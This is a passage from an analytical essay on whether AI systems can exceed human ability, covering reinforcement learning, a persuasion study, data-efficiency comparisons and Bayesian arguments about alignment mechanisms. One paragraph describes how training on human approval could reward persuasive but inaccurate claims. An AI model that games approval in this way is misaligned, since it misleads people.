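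A more detailed comparison suggests that reinforcement learning makes few but important changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next words. They made this substitution at only about 4% of positions, yet the score rose to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the full gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

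Most of the improvement depended on what the trained model had learned, since the score was only 14.7% when the researchers inserted the base model's own first choices at the points of disagreement. Each inserted word also affects everything written after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. The models' agreement on most words doesn't show that the base model could already do the mathematics with only a little help, just as a weak chess player may agree with a much stronger one on most moves without having the same skill. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* treats the wider dispute as still open.

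Part of the dispute is about what "already present" means. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, so they restrict the claim to a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. On that definition, they make a good case that reinforcement learning, as researchers ordinarily applied it to open models in 2025, mostly made existing abilities more reliable. They leave open whether much more training would change this.

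The dispute matters less than it seems to for whether human performance is a ceiling. People who compare a system with a surgeon or a programmer usually care about its first attempt. A model that raises its success rate from one in 500 to nine in ten could go from useless to better than any expert, even if its base model might have written every one of its solutions. Yue and colleagues' bound is also what the base model can reach in many attempts, and nobody has shown that this matches the best human performance.

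### AI systems against debaters and fundraisers

Some of the best recent evidence on whether these systems can beat skilled people comes from a study of persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Thousands of people in Britain discussed a political question by text with either a person or one of several leading AI models, without being told which. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much further they moved towards the persuader's side, on average, than people who had chatted about something unrelated.

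| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies had an individual estimated effect larger than the AI average. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and those with an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

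The models had read the work of excellent persuaders and a great deal of bad argument, and they did better than the best people the researchers could recruit. Human performance was therefore not a ceiling for this task and these people. The result is a good test of the wider claim that a system that starts from human examples can't surpass the people who provided them, though it isn't a clean test of copying, because companies also train such models with reinforcement learning.

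The AI models led because they wrote longer messages in less time. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version in which the models had to write messages of human length at human speed. They also let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The restricted models and the coached debaters did equally well, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Without the restriction, the models still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

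Most of the AI models' advantage seems to come from something like human physical limits, since nobody can type 294 words in a second. This could support a narrower ceiling, on the quality of an argument rather than its total effect. But even the restricted models had about twice the effect of ordinary members of the public, who are much closer to the typical author of text on the internet. If imitation stopped at the average of its sources, the models wouldn't have matched debating champions.

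The AI models' lead over human persuaders was measured only in text conversations between strangers, with people who had signed up for online studies. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared.

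### Where a limit might remain

Winning at chess or changing someone's mind is different from discovering something nobody knew. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have argued that large language models are cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. Gopnik contrasts this with how children learn about the world by acting on it and seeing what happens. This view is compatible with transcendence, because a model, like a library, can contain far more than any one person knows without running experiments.

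In 1700, many physicians recommended bloodletting for fevers. If a model were trained only on medical books from that time, voting wouldn't correct this mistake, because the physicians didn't make it independently. Choosing the best-informed authors wouldn't help either, since eminent physicians believed it too. The model might do better by combining scattered records of patients who were and weren't bled, but the experiments on joining facts suggest that this is the hardest method, and the records might not exist. Without such records, somebody would have to treat some patients without bloodletting and count how many survived.

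Reinforcement learning could supply that missing test, but only where someone can score the result. When the score comes from people's opinions, a model can learn to impress them instead of being right. In the persuasion experiments, conversations with more factual claims tended to move people's views further, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. Training a model to convince people would therefore strongly reward making more claims, with very little reward for making them accurate.

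This is a serious limit, but it isn't the same as the best human performance. Judges can often recognise work they couldn't have produced, as a reader can recognise a novel better than any she could write. The limit also changes whenever somebody finds a better test. A medical model that could learn from the results of new trials would no longer depend on what physicians had believed.

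## What the gap in data efficiency shows

People are generally more data-efficient than today's AI systems. A model that learned medicine from trial results, for example, would probably need far more of them than a doctor does. Some writers conclude from this gap that AI is still far from human ability. Others conclude that a much better learning algorithm remains to be found, since brains already seem to have one.

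### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million}$$

words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable ones available, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model predicts). Ten trillion is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is near the top of his own range.

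Both numbers are rough estimates. Recordings of families with children under four suggest that a child hears a few million adult words a year, while Patel's rate gives nearly 12 million. Older children also read and go to school, but a typical total could easily be half of Patel's. The companies with the leading closed models don't usually publish how much text they train on, but Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion. These are 75,000 and 180,000 times Patel's figure for a person, so a ratio of roughly 100,000 is easier to defend than a million.

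The bigger problem is that the ratio compares how much text a person and a model learn from, but doesn't account for how much each one learns. Nobody who has read 200 million words can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Korea, as a model can. The model needs some of its extra text to learn this wider range of things. A model that knew only what one well-read adult knows might need much less text, though nobody knows how much less.

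Comparing single skills avoids some of this problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as that teenager, even counting the 16 years of life before the first lesson, or about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, or 400 million hours at 25 miles an hour, which is about 4,300 times the teenager's total. Waymo's 200 million miles come to only about 86 times the teenager's total, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither company necessarily needed all these miles for training, so Patel's range looks plausible for Tesla and uncertain for Waymo.

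Patel also argues that models still learn inefficiently after their initial training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each skill. A model might make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a textbook problem that a student might try once or twice. Patel's evidence for the claim about new skills is mostly job advertisements rather than research. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. But it loses what it learned when the conversation ends, so developers use the expensive training to make a skill permanent.

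### Training on as many words as a child hears

A fairer test trains a network on roughly as much language as a child gets and then checks what it has learned. Researchers have run a competition of this kind, BabyLM, since 2023. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) is the call for entries to the fourth, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

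The main grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results from BabyLM and similar projects. The best network scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score about 90%. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children seem to process grammar much as adults do.

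That gap is surprisingly small. Some BabyLM entries also did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. For ordinary grammar of this kind, nearly all of the extra text seems to make little difference, so the ratio of 100,000 does not measure how badly networks learn grammar.

The amount of training data does affect other abilities. Every entry scored below people on a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also found that their networks didn't reliably learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the circuits for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 12 to 25 times what Patel estimates a typical person has heard and read by adulthood.

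Rare grammar is also harder for networks. To turn "The girl who is singing is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is", not the first, to the front. Networks trained on up to 50 million words did little better than chance on questions like this, and more text didn't help. Training on speech addressed to children rather than Wikipedia made no consistent difference. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and networks learn in different ways. That seems right, though a test insensitive to the kind of text would produce the same result.

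The BabyLM organisers seem more optimistic. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first round that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. The two conclusions differ mostly because one is based on tests of common constructions and the other on tests of rare ones. The term "human-sized" also understates the networks' exposure to language, because they are allowed up to ten passes over the same words, and had no limit before 2025, while a child hears most sentences once.

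### Why a larger network would not close the gap

Larger networks learn more from each token, so one might hope that giving models as many weights as the brain has connections would bring them up to human data efficiency. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion weights, so models would need to be about 20 times larger.

Patel answers with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, in a paper known as Chinchilla. For a network with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, the loss is approximately

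$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a small network, and the third is the extra loss from training on little data.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore keep adjusting the two until 1% more weights would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more data. At that point

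$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Now make the network infinitely large. The second term vanishes, which leaves room to cut the data from $D$ to some smaller amount $D'$ without raising the loss:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

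Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5. An infinitely large network would still need more than a tenth of the data, so a 100,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 12,000-fold.

Patel says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and this is correct. A 2024 re-analysis of the same experiments found exponents near 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of 7. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, the factor stays below $e^{1/\alpha}$, or about 19, for any positive $\beta$.

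The assumption about the budget matters more. Developers often train a small network on far more data than the formula recommends, because small networks are cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights and trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the largest. With the Chinchilla constants, its size penalty is about twice its data penalty, so an infinitely large network could match it with about 55 times less data. That saving is much larger than the factor of 8.5, but still far below 100,000.

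The calculation is sound, but it describes only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to networks with at most about 16 billion weights, so applying it to an infinitely large network is a long extrapolation. They also used mostly fresh text, whereas up to four passes over the same text can work almost as well as four times as much new text. The formula's constants are specific to one kind of network and one learning algorithm. When Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write new documents related to the ones it had trained on, they got up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. A change like this shifts the curve that the formula describes.

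Loss is also an odd measure for this comparison, because people are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. A person who has read 200 million words has not reached a frontier model's loss, but has become competent at living, working and talking by some other route. The formula calculates what is needed to match a frontier model's predictions, and nobody has shown that a learner needs predictions that good to be as capable as a person.

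### What people know before they start

Another writer argued in 2026 that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. On this account, people bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new task, brains are much larger than most networks, and language models lack a kind of planning that brains probably use.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much prior knowledge helps people learn a new video game. They took a simple game with ladders, monsters and keys, and removed cues that people use to recognise things and work out what they do. They drew the objects as plain blocks, added blocks that did nothing, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, people took more than 20 minutes, explored almost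 at random, and often resorted to memorising moves. Removing most of these cues hardly affected an artificial learner, which the researchers tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on them.

Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore prior knowledge about things like ladders. But a tenfold slowdown is small compared with a factor of 100,000, and people playing the masked game still understood that objects persist and that actions have effects. More importantly, if people acquired this knowledge during their lives, it came from their limited experience and belongs in the comparison, which is why Patel counted the teenager's first 16 years.

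If evolution supplied the knowledge instead, that knowledge had to fit into the genome, whose 3 billion letters hold less than a gigabyte. Patel points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained model, though it could contain a good starting point. One experiment suggests that a useful starting point can be quite small. Before training a network on any text, researchers trained it on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple rules had generated on a grid. It then learned language better than a network first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text.

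The evidence on planning comes from EfficientZero V2, a program that learned 26 Atari games with about two hours of play in each and no previous knowledge. It builds its own model of the game, tries out moves inside that model, and learns repeatedly from old experience. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human baseline scores 1, its median score was 1.29, and it beat the human baseline in 15 games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000, compared with about 8,500 for the human baseline. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for the human baseline.

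In 15 games, a program that started from scratch needed no more than two hours, which seems to be the best single piece of evidence that networks don't have to learn slowly. People do well in Private Eye partly because they understand what a detective is looking for, which fits Dubey's result. Whether the same method can learn a language or a profession is a much larger question, and nobody has built a general model of the world good enough to train a program inside.

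The point about size applies best to cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed weights, while the driver's brain has perhaps 150 trillion connections. If a connection is worth about one weight (a very rough assumption), the network is nearly 5,000 times smaller and needs more data to compensate. This might explain much of the gap in driving, but it explains less of the gap for large language models, where Patel's calculation applies.

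Steven Byrnes wasn't persuaded, and suggested a comparison that includes the teenager's earlier life. Any known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years to explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If that produced a good driver, he argued, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than Waymo's and Tesla's approaches. The other writer replied that the resulting network might be too big for a car's computer, and put a 60% chance on a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, so Byrnes is right that today's algorithms haven't matched people even on fair terms, but that doesn't show how different a successful algorithm would have to be.

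Byrnes also objected to discounting imagined experience. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million, because a person who is imagining a game isn't taking in anything else, and nobody has time to imagine that many. Whether to count imagined games matters a lot to someone asking whether networks learn like brains, but hardly at all to a developer who is short of real data.

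### Counting what children see

Children also learn from what they see and touch, and counting this input can reverse the gap. The same critic estimated that a child's eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or about 2,400 trillion bits by the age of 12. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 160 trillion bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that corpus.

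Byrnes replied that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as everyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, people can learn to reason with less than 1% of the usual data, so the quantity of sensory data probably doesn't explain human intelligence. Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), adds that most of this data is repetitive. Someone who spends an hour looking at a computer screen in a quiet room receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them.

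Patel goes further and claims that deaf people who sign and read get far fewer than 200 million words and do fine. This claim is less convincing, because a child with signing parents can be surrounded by language all day.

However, the evidence from blind people doesn't restore the 100,000-fold gap based on word counts. If vision supplies 99% of a child's 2,400 trillion bits, a blind child still gets up to 24 trillion bits from the other senses, about a seventh of the text corpus. Blindness does show that raw bits are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Word counts are also a poor measure, because they leave out what toddlers learn from experience, such as what happens when a cup tips over. A better measure would count only what a learner couldn't already have predicted, and nobody has calculated that for a childhood.

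### Opposite conclusions from one gap

Byrnes believes that brains use a much better algorithm than today's networks, and that somebody will eventually discover it. He has guessed that an AI with general human-level ability could then run on a single gaming graphics card, and might even be trained from scratch on one. His main reason is an estimate of how much computation the brain does, not data efficiency. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap in data efficiency and concludes that such an AI isn't coming soon, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

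When somebody described these views as nearly opposite, Byrnes objected that they are quite compatible. He has a point, since on both views current algorithms lack something important. They differ over how hard it will be to find, and the ratio of 100,000 has no bearing on that. Closing a large gap might take fifty years, or only one good idea. So people who cite the gap as a reason for calm or for alarm are also assuming something about the pace of future research, which the comparison with people can't establish.

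Others doubt that brains have the better algorithm. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023 that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". He reasoned that the brain has around 100 trillion connections, while GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion and still stored far more knowledge than any one person.

Hinton and Patel can both be right because they measure different things. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 37 tokens per weight. A person gets about one word for every 500,000 connections. The network's algorithm is good at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. The brain has many more connections, and its algorithm is good at using them to learn from little text. Which algorithm is better depends on whether connections or data are scarce. A person can't easily get more data because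 life is short, while a developer pays for every weight each time the model runs.

Starting from this difference, Branwen suggests that brains are enormously oversized for the data they get, and that they learn through very large adjustments instead of many small ones. Such a learner would be bad at memorising, because each new lesson would disturb the old ones. But it wouldn't settle early on shallow tricks that happen to fit the data, so it might eventually learn a general rule. This would explain why people forget nearly everything they read and still reason well about new cases, while language models can recite whole pages and then make baffling mistakes.

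A small version of this happens in some experiments. A network learning arithmetic may first memorise every training example and fail on all other problems. Long after it has stopped making mistakes on the examples, it gradually begins to solve new problems because it has found a general method. Branwen proposes looking for something similar in a model with trillions of weights, trained for relatively few steps with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls.

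Branwen labels his confidence in this idea "unlikely", which seems fair, since nobody has run the experiment at that scale. The idea is still useful because it shows that Patel's calculation leaves out changes to the training method. Under the Chinchilla formula, extra size saves at most a factor of 8.5, but Branwen would change the method as well as the size, and the formula doesn't cover changes in method.

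Branwen's case against the rival explanations for the gap is stronger than his case for his own. In his account, none of the many proposed learning rules that a brain could plausibly use does better than backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights. Choosing what to learn about doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, and Branwen spent weeks of his own childhood running Mario into the first pit to hear the noise. He also lists narrower comparisons in which networks perform comparably, including one with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality. If networks do about as well as animals when both start with little and see the same things, the learning rule may not explain the gap.

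### What follows for ceilings, existence proofs and resource estimates

The gap in data efficiency does not establish a ceiling on what AI systems can do. A learner that needs 100,000 times as much text as a person can still outperform people if somebody provides the text, as the championship debaters found. In Patel's example, a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never finish, but a company can train a model on all of them and spread the cost over billions of conversations. Kokotajlo's objection about jobs with few examples still applies, and Patel thinks software engineers often face problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. His forecast is about current methods, and showing that no other method could do better would take a separate argument.

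People provide a stronger existence proof than the usual one, because they show that a learner with a body, a childhood and a genome can reach general competence on about 200 million words. General competence therefore doesn't require trillions of words. But the human example doesn't show which of these ingredients makes that possible, or that the same learning could run efficiently on computer chips. EfficientZero V2 is an existence proof for an artificial network, but only for 15 arcade games.

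Of the conclusions drawn from human learning, estimates of the resources a machine needs are the least reliable. For some Atari games, a machine needs about as much practice as a person. On the sentence pairs in the BabyLM test, a network trained on as many words as a child gets comes close to adult performance. To produce the full range of a frontier model's abilities, developers have used around 100,000 times as much text as one person gets. Because these ratios vary so much, one can infer almost nothing from a surgeon's ten years of training about how many operations a machine would have to see, unless one also knows what the machine has already learned and how it learns. Developers can also reduce the data needed by using more computation, as EfficientZero V2 does when it plans, so there may be no single amount of data that a skill requires.

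The estimates could also go out of date quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that AI systems are less data-efficient than people, but argues that AI systems doing AI research could find a much more efficient algorithm. The learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess is useless at Go, so an algorithm discovered inside a data centre might well work on tasks outside it. Until the AI systems found such an algorithm, the gap would slow their research. Today's models understand current techniques partly because people have written millions of tutorials, posts and programs that use them, and there would be no such examples for a technique that an AI system had just invented.

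## Reasoning about mechanisms nobody has identified

If Byrnes is right that brains use a learning algorithm nobody has discovered, any list of the mechanisms behind human ability is missing something important. Lists of the mechanisms behind human kindness are incomplete too, and the 2022 dispute about whether those mechanisms scale ended on this point. The commenter who had raised the worry about power conceded that, without a complete list, nobody can rule out an unknown mechanism that scales more easily.

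The list is certainly incomplete. Even Byrnes's account of social drives, the most detailed so far, has trouble explaining gratitude and the origin of new norms. But the mechanisms missing from the list may not include one that scales, and it would take further evidence to show that one does.

### What a failed search shows

The thirty failures are still evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the right key was to be among the ones you tried.

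Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that a scalable mechanism exists, and let $d$ be the chance that a search would find it if it does. The search fails if there is no such mechanism, which has probability $1-p$, or if there is one and everybody misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$. After a failed search, the chance that a scalable mechanism exists is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

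| Chance before the search | After a search with $d$ = 20% | After a search with $d$ = 50% | After a search with $d$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 29% |

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, derives the same formula by asking what is right about the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Never having come across a pink elephant is some evidence that there are none, and it is better evidence if somebody has searched diligently. In Dellsén's numerical example, 80% of the theories in some group have an equally good rival, and scientists find such rivals 90% of the time. If they haven't found a rival to one of these theories, the chance that it has one is about 29%.

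In 2022, neither side could point to a mechanism known to scale. They disagreed mostly about $d$. The sceptic said that many people had already considered the human mechanisms and rejected the ones they could think of. These searches might be hard to see from outside, since someone who rejects a mechanism doesn't publish an alignment method based on it. Turner replied that earlier investigators hadn't had good guesses about the mechanisms, and that in his experience researchers tended to stop looking once they had called humans "hacky kludges".

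Another commenter compared Turner's post to announcing that nuclear forces are an untapped source of energy, which is true but useless unless somebody knows how to use it. The reply was that people have tried hard to get energy from nuclear forces, whereas nobody had made a comparable effort to learn about alignment from humans. If that's right, failure is much more informative in the nuclear case.

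Dellsén suggests four signs that a search was likely to succeed. The subject wasn't too foreign to everyday thinking, the researchers were willing to consider new approaches, many capable people were looking, and they had plenty of time. By these standards the search looked weak in 2022. Few people worked on AI alignment, and large language models, which gave them something to compare with a child's learning, were only a few years old. Psychologists and philosophers had studied kindness for much longer, but they had little reason to ask whether it would survive in a mind far more capable than ours. So $d$ was probably much closer to 20% than to 90%.

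The number of people who have looked for a mechanism without finding one can be misleading. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a mechanism exists, and each of ten researchers has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will find an existing mechanism 89% of the time, so if all ten fail, the chance that it exists falls to about 10%. If all ten have the same blind spot, they are no better than one researcher, and the chance falls only to 44%. This supports Turner's plan to revisit the question after each major discovery about AI, because a new idea may remove a shared blind spot.

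It is also unclear what counts as finding a mechanism. If it means showing that a mechanism works in a superintelligence, nobody could have done that, because no superintelligence exists to test it on. Then $d$ is close to zero, and the failure is hardly evidence. If it only means proposing a mechanism that might scale, the search hasn't clearly failed, since nobody has ruled out Byrnes's circuit. The formula is most useful for a standard in between, such as a detailed proposal that survives serious criticism. To meet that standard, researchers have to think of the mechanism and judge it correctly. If they have a 60% chance of thinking of it, and a 50% chance of recognising its promise once they do, $d$ is only 30%.

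### Stanford's argument from the history of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists regularly fail to think of good theories that their evidence already supports, which he calls unconceived alternatives. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of mechanics, which went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to today's theories. When each earlier theory was dominant, the available evidence also strongly supported the theories that would later replace it, but scientists hadn't yet thought of them.

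Stanford thinks this has happened in nearly every scientific field. He infers from the record of past theories that our best current ones probably also have rivals that fit today's evidence equally well and that nobody has thought of. He calls this inference the new induction.

One common reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Philip Kitcher, is "give us a rival explanation", and then we'll consider whether it threatens our confidence. This is reasonable for a physicist who has to get on with work. But it gives no estimate of how likely a rival is to exist, and somebody deciding whether to trust a superintelligence needs that estimate.

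Dellsén makes the better objection that present theories may differ from past ones in the way that matters. If it has rained for three days but the barometer rose this morning, three wet days are a weak reason to expect rain today. Likewise, if a larger and more skilled community has spent longer looking for rivals to a current theory, the failures of earlier scientists are a weak reason to think that undiscovered rivals exist. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) goes further, denying that history gives us evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular fields. It still requires anyone who believes a theory to provide evidence that the theory probably has no such alternatives.

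Dellsén's objection might defend a well-tested theory in chemistry, but it does little to defend theories of how people come to care about each other. That field has no successful theory yet, so it has no long record of searching for rivals to one. We should therefore expect its current theories to have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

But a new theory needn't add a new mechanism. Newton and Descartes explained the motion of the same planets very differently. A better theory of kindness might even shorten the list of mechanisms. Byrnes thinks a single circuit makes people sympathetic and also makes them want to be liked, so two items that looked separate may have one cause. Researchers could replace every current theory of kindness without finding a mechanism that scales. Stanford's argument therefore supports the claim that the list is incomplete, which was already certain, but doesn't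 show that anything missing from it works in a superintelligence.

### When finding no alternative is evidence

Particle physicists detected the Higgs boson in 2012, but they had been confident for decades that something like it existed. One reason was that nobody could find another kind of theory that fitted the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) worked out when failing to find an alternative should make us more confident in the theory we already have.

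Their answer depends on how many alternatives exist. If there are very few, scientists are less likely to find one. They are also more likely to have the right theory already, because there are fewer wrong theories they could have chosen instead. So failure to find an alternative is evidence that there are few of them, and this is in turn evidence for the existing theory. The proof requires the following assumptions:

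- Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The number of alternatives doesn't depend on how hard the problem is.
- Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists already have the right theory.
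- There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives that we can't rule out and that would make a real difference both to the search and to our trust in the theory.

We can use part of this reasoning to estimate how many scalable mechanisms exist. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that there are none, one, five or ten, and that the search has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. If there are $k$ mechanisms, the search finds nothing with probability $0.8^k$.

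| Number of scalable mechanisms | Chance that the search finds none | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 80% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% | 5% |

The failed search makes it unlikely that many scalable mechanisms exist, but it raises the chance that exactly one does. It should therefore discourage someone who hopes to find a single working mechanism less than someone who expected many.

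Dawid and colleagues point out a serious weakness in their own argument. A failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for current science, and sometimes it supports this more strongly than it supports the theory. For example, a scalable mechanism might have a 50% chance of existing, and finding it might be equally likely to be easy or hard. If it exists, a search might succeed 90% of the time when the problem is easy and 10% when it is hard. After one failed search, the chance that the mechanism exists would fall from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard would rise from 50% to 63%.

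The chance that another search of the same kind will succeed also falls, from 25% to 6%. If the mechanism exists and the first search missed it, the problem is probably hard, and the same methods will probably miss it again. The failed search is therefore a reason to try different methods, but it doesn't justify concluding that no mechanism exists.

In this example, the existence of a mechanism doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, but for brains it might. A more complicated brain could contain more mechanisms and also make each of them harder to find, so a failed search would be weaker evidence. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, generalised the theorem to deal with this kind of dependence. The dependence therefore doesn't invalidate the argument, but it could change how much we should conclude from a failed search.

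Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof can't guarantee more than negligible support. Suppose a theory is 90% likely to be right if it has no alternatives and 10% likely if it has many, and that scientists miss the alternatives half the time. Someone who initially sees a 1% chance that there are no alternatives should raise their confidence in the theory from 10.8% to 11.6% if scientists find none. If they initially put that chance at 50%, their confidence in the theory should rise from 50% to 63%. The theorem holds in both cases, but only the second increase is large enough to act on.

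Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that in a successful field it's plausible to start with the expectations the argument needs. This is a good reply for particle physics, because a long run of correct predictions suggests that physicists don't usually have many alternatives. The study of how people acquire values has no such record. So the argument gives little support to either side of the 2022 dispute, whether for the claim that the known mechanisms are the only ones or for the claim that shard theory must be right because nobody has proposed anything better.

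### Estimating what is missing from a sample

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list leaves out without knowing what the missing items are. IMAGINARY's *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula* tells how the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing discovered it during the Second World War. If you have made $n$ observations, and $N_1$ kinds of thing have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately

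$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 40 researchers each name one mechanism that makes people kind, thirteen might say sympathy, ten the desire for approval, eight the return of favours and five fear of punishment, while the other four each name something that nobody else mentions. The estimated chance that the next researcher will name a mechanism that isn't on the list is then $4/40$, or about 10%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why this works. Suppose we set aside each of the 40 answers in turn. An answer would have been new to somebody who had heard the other 39 only if nobody else gave it, so the share that would have been new is the number of answers given once, divided by 40.

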